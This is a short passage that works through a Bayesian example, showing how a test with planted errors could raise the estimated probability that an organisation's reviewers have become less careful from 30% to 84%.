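A test with planted errors could do much more to change the belief that reviewers have become less careful. Suppose the share of planted errors that an organisation's reviewers find has a 60% chance of falling by ten percentage points if they have become less careful, and a 5% chance if they have not. Such a drop would raise the belief from the same initial 30% to 84%, though only for the reviewers who took the test.
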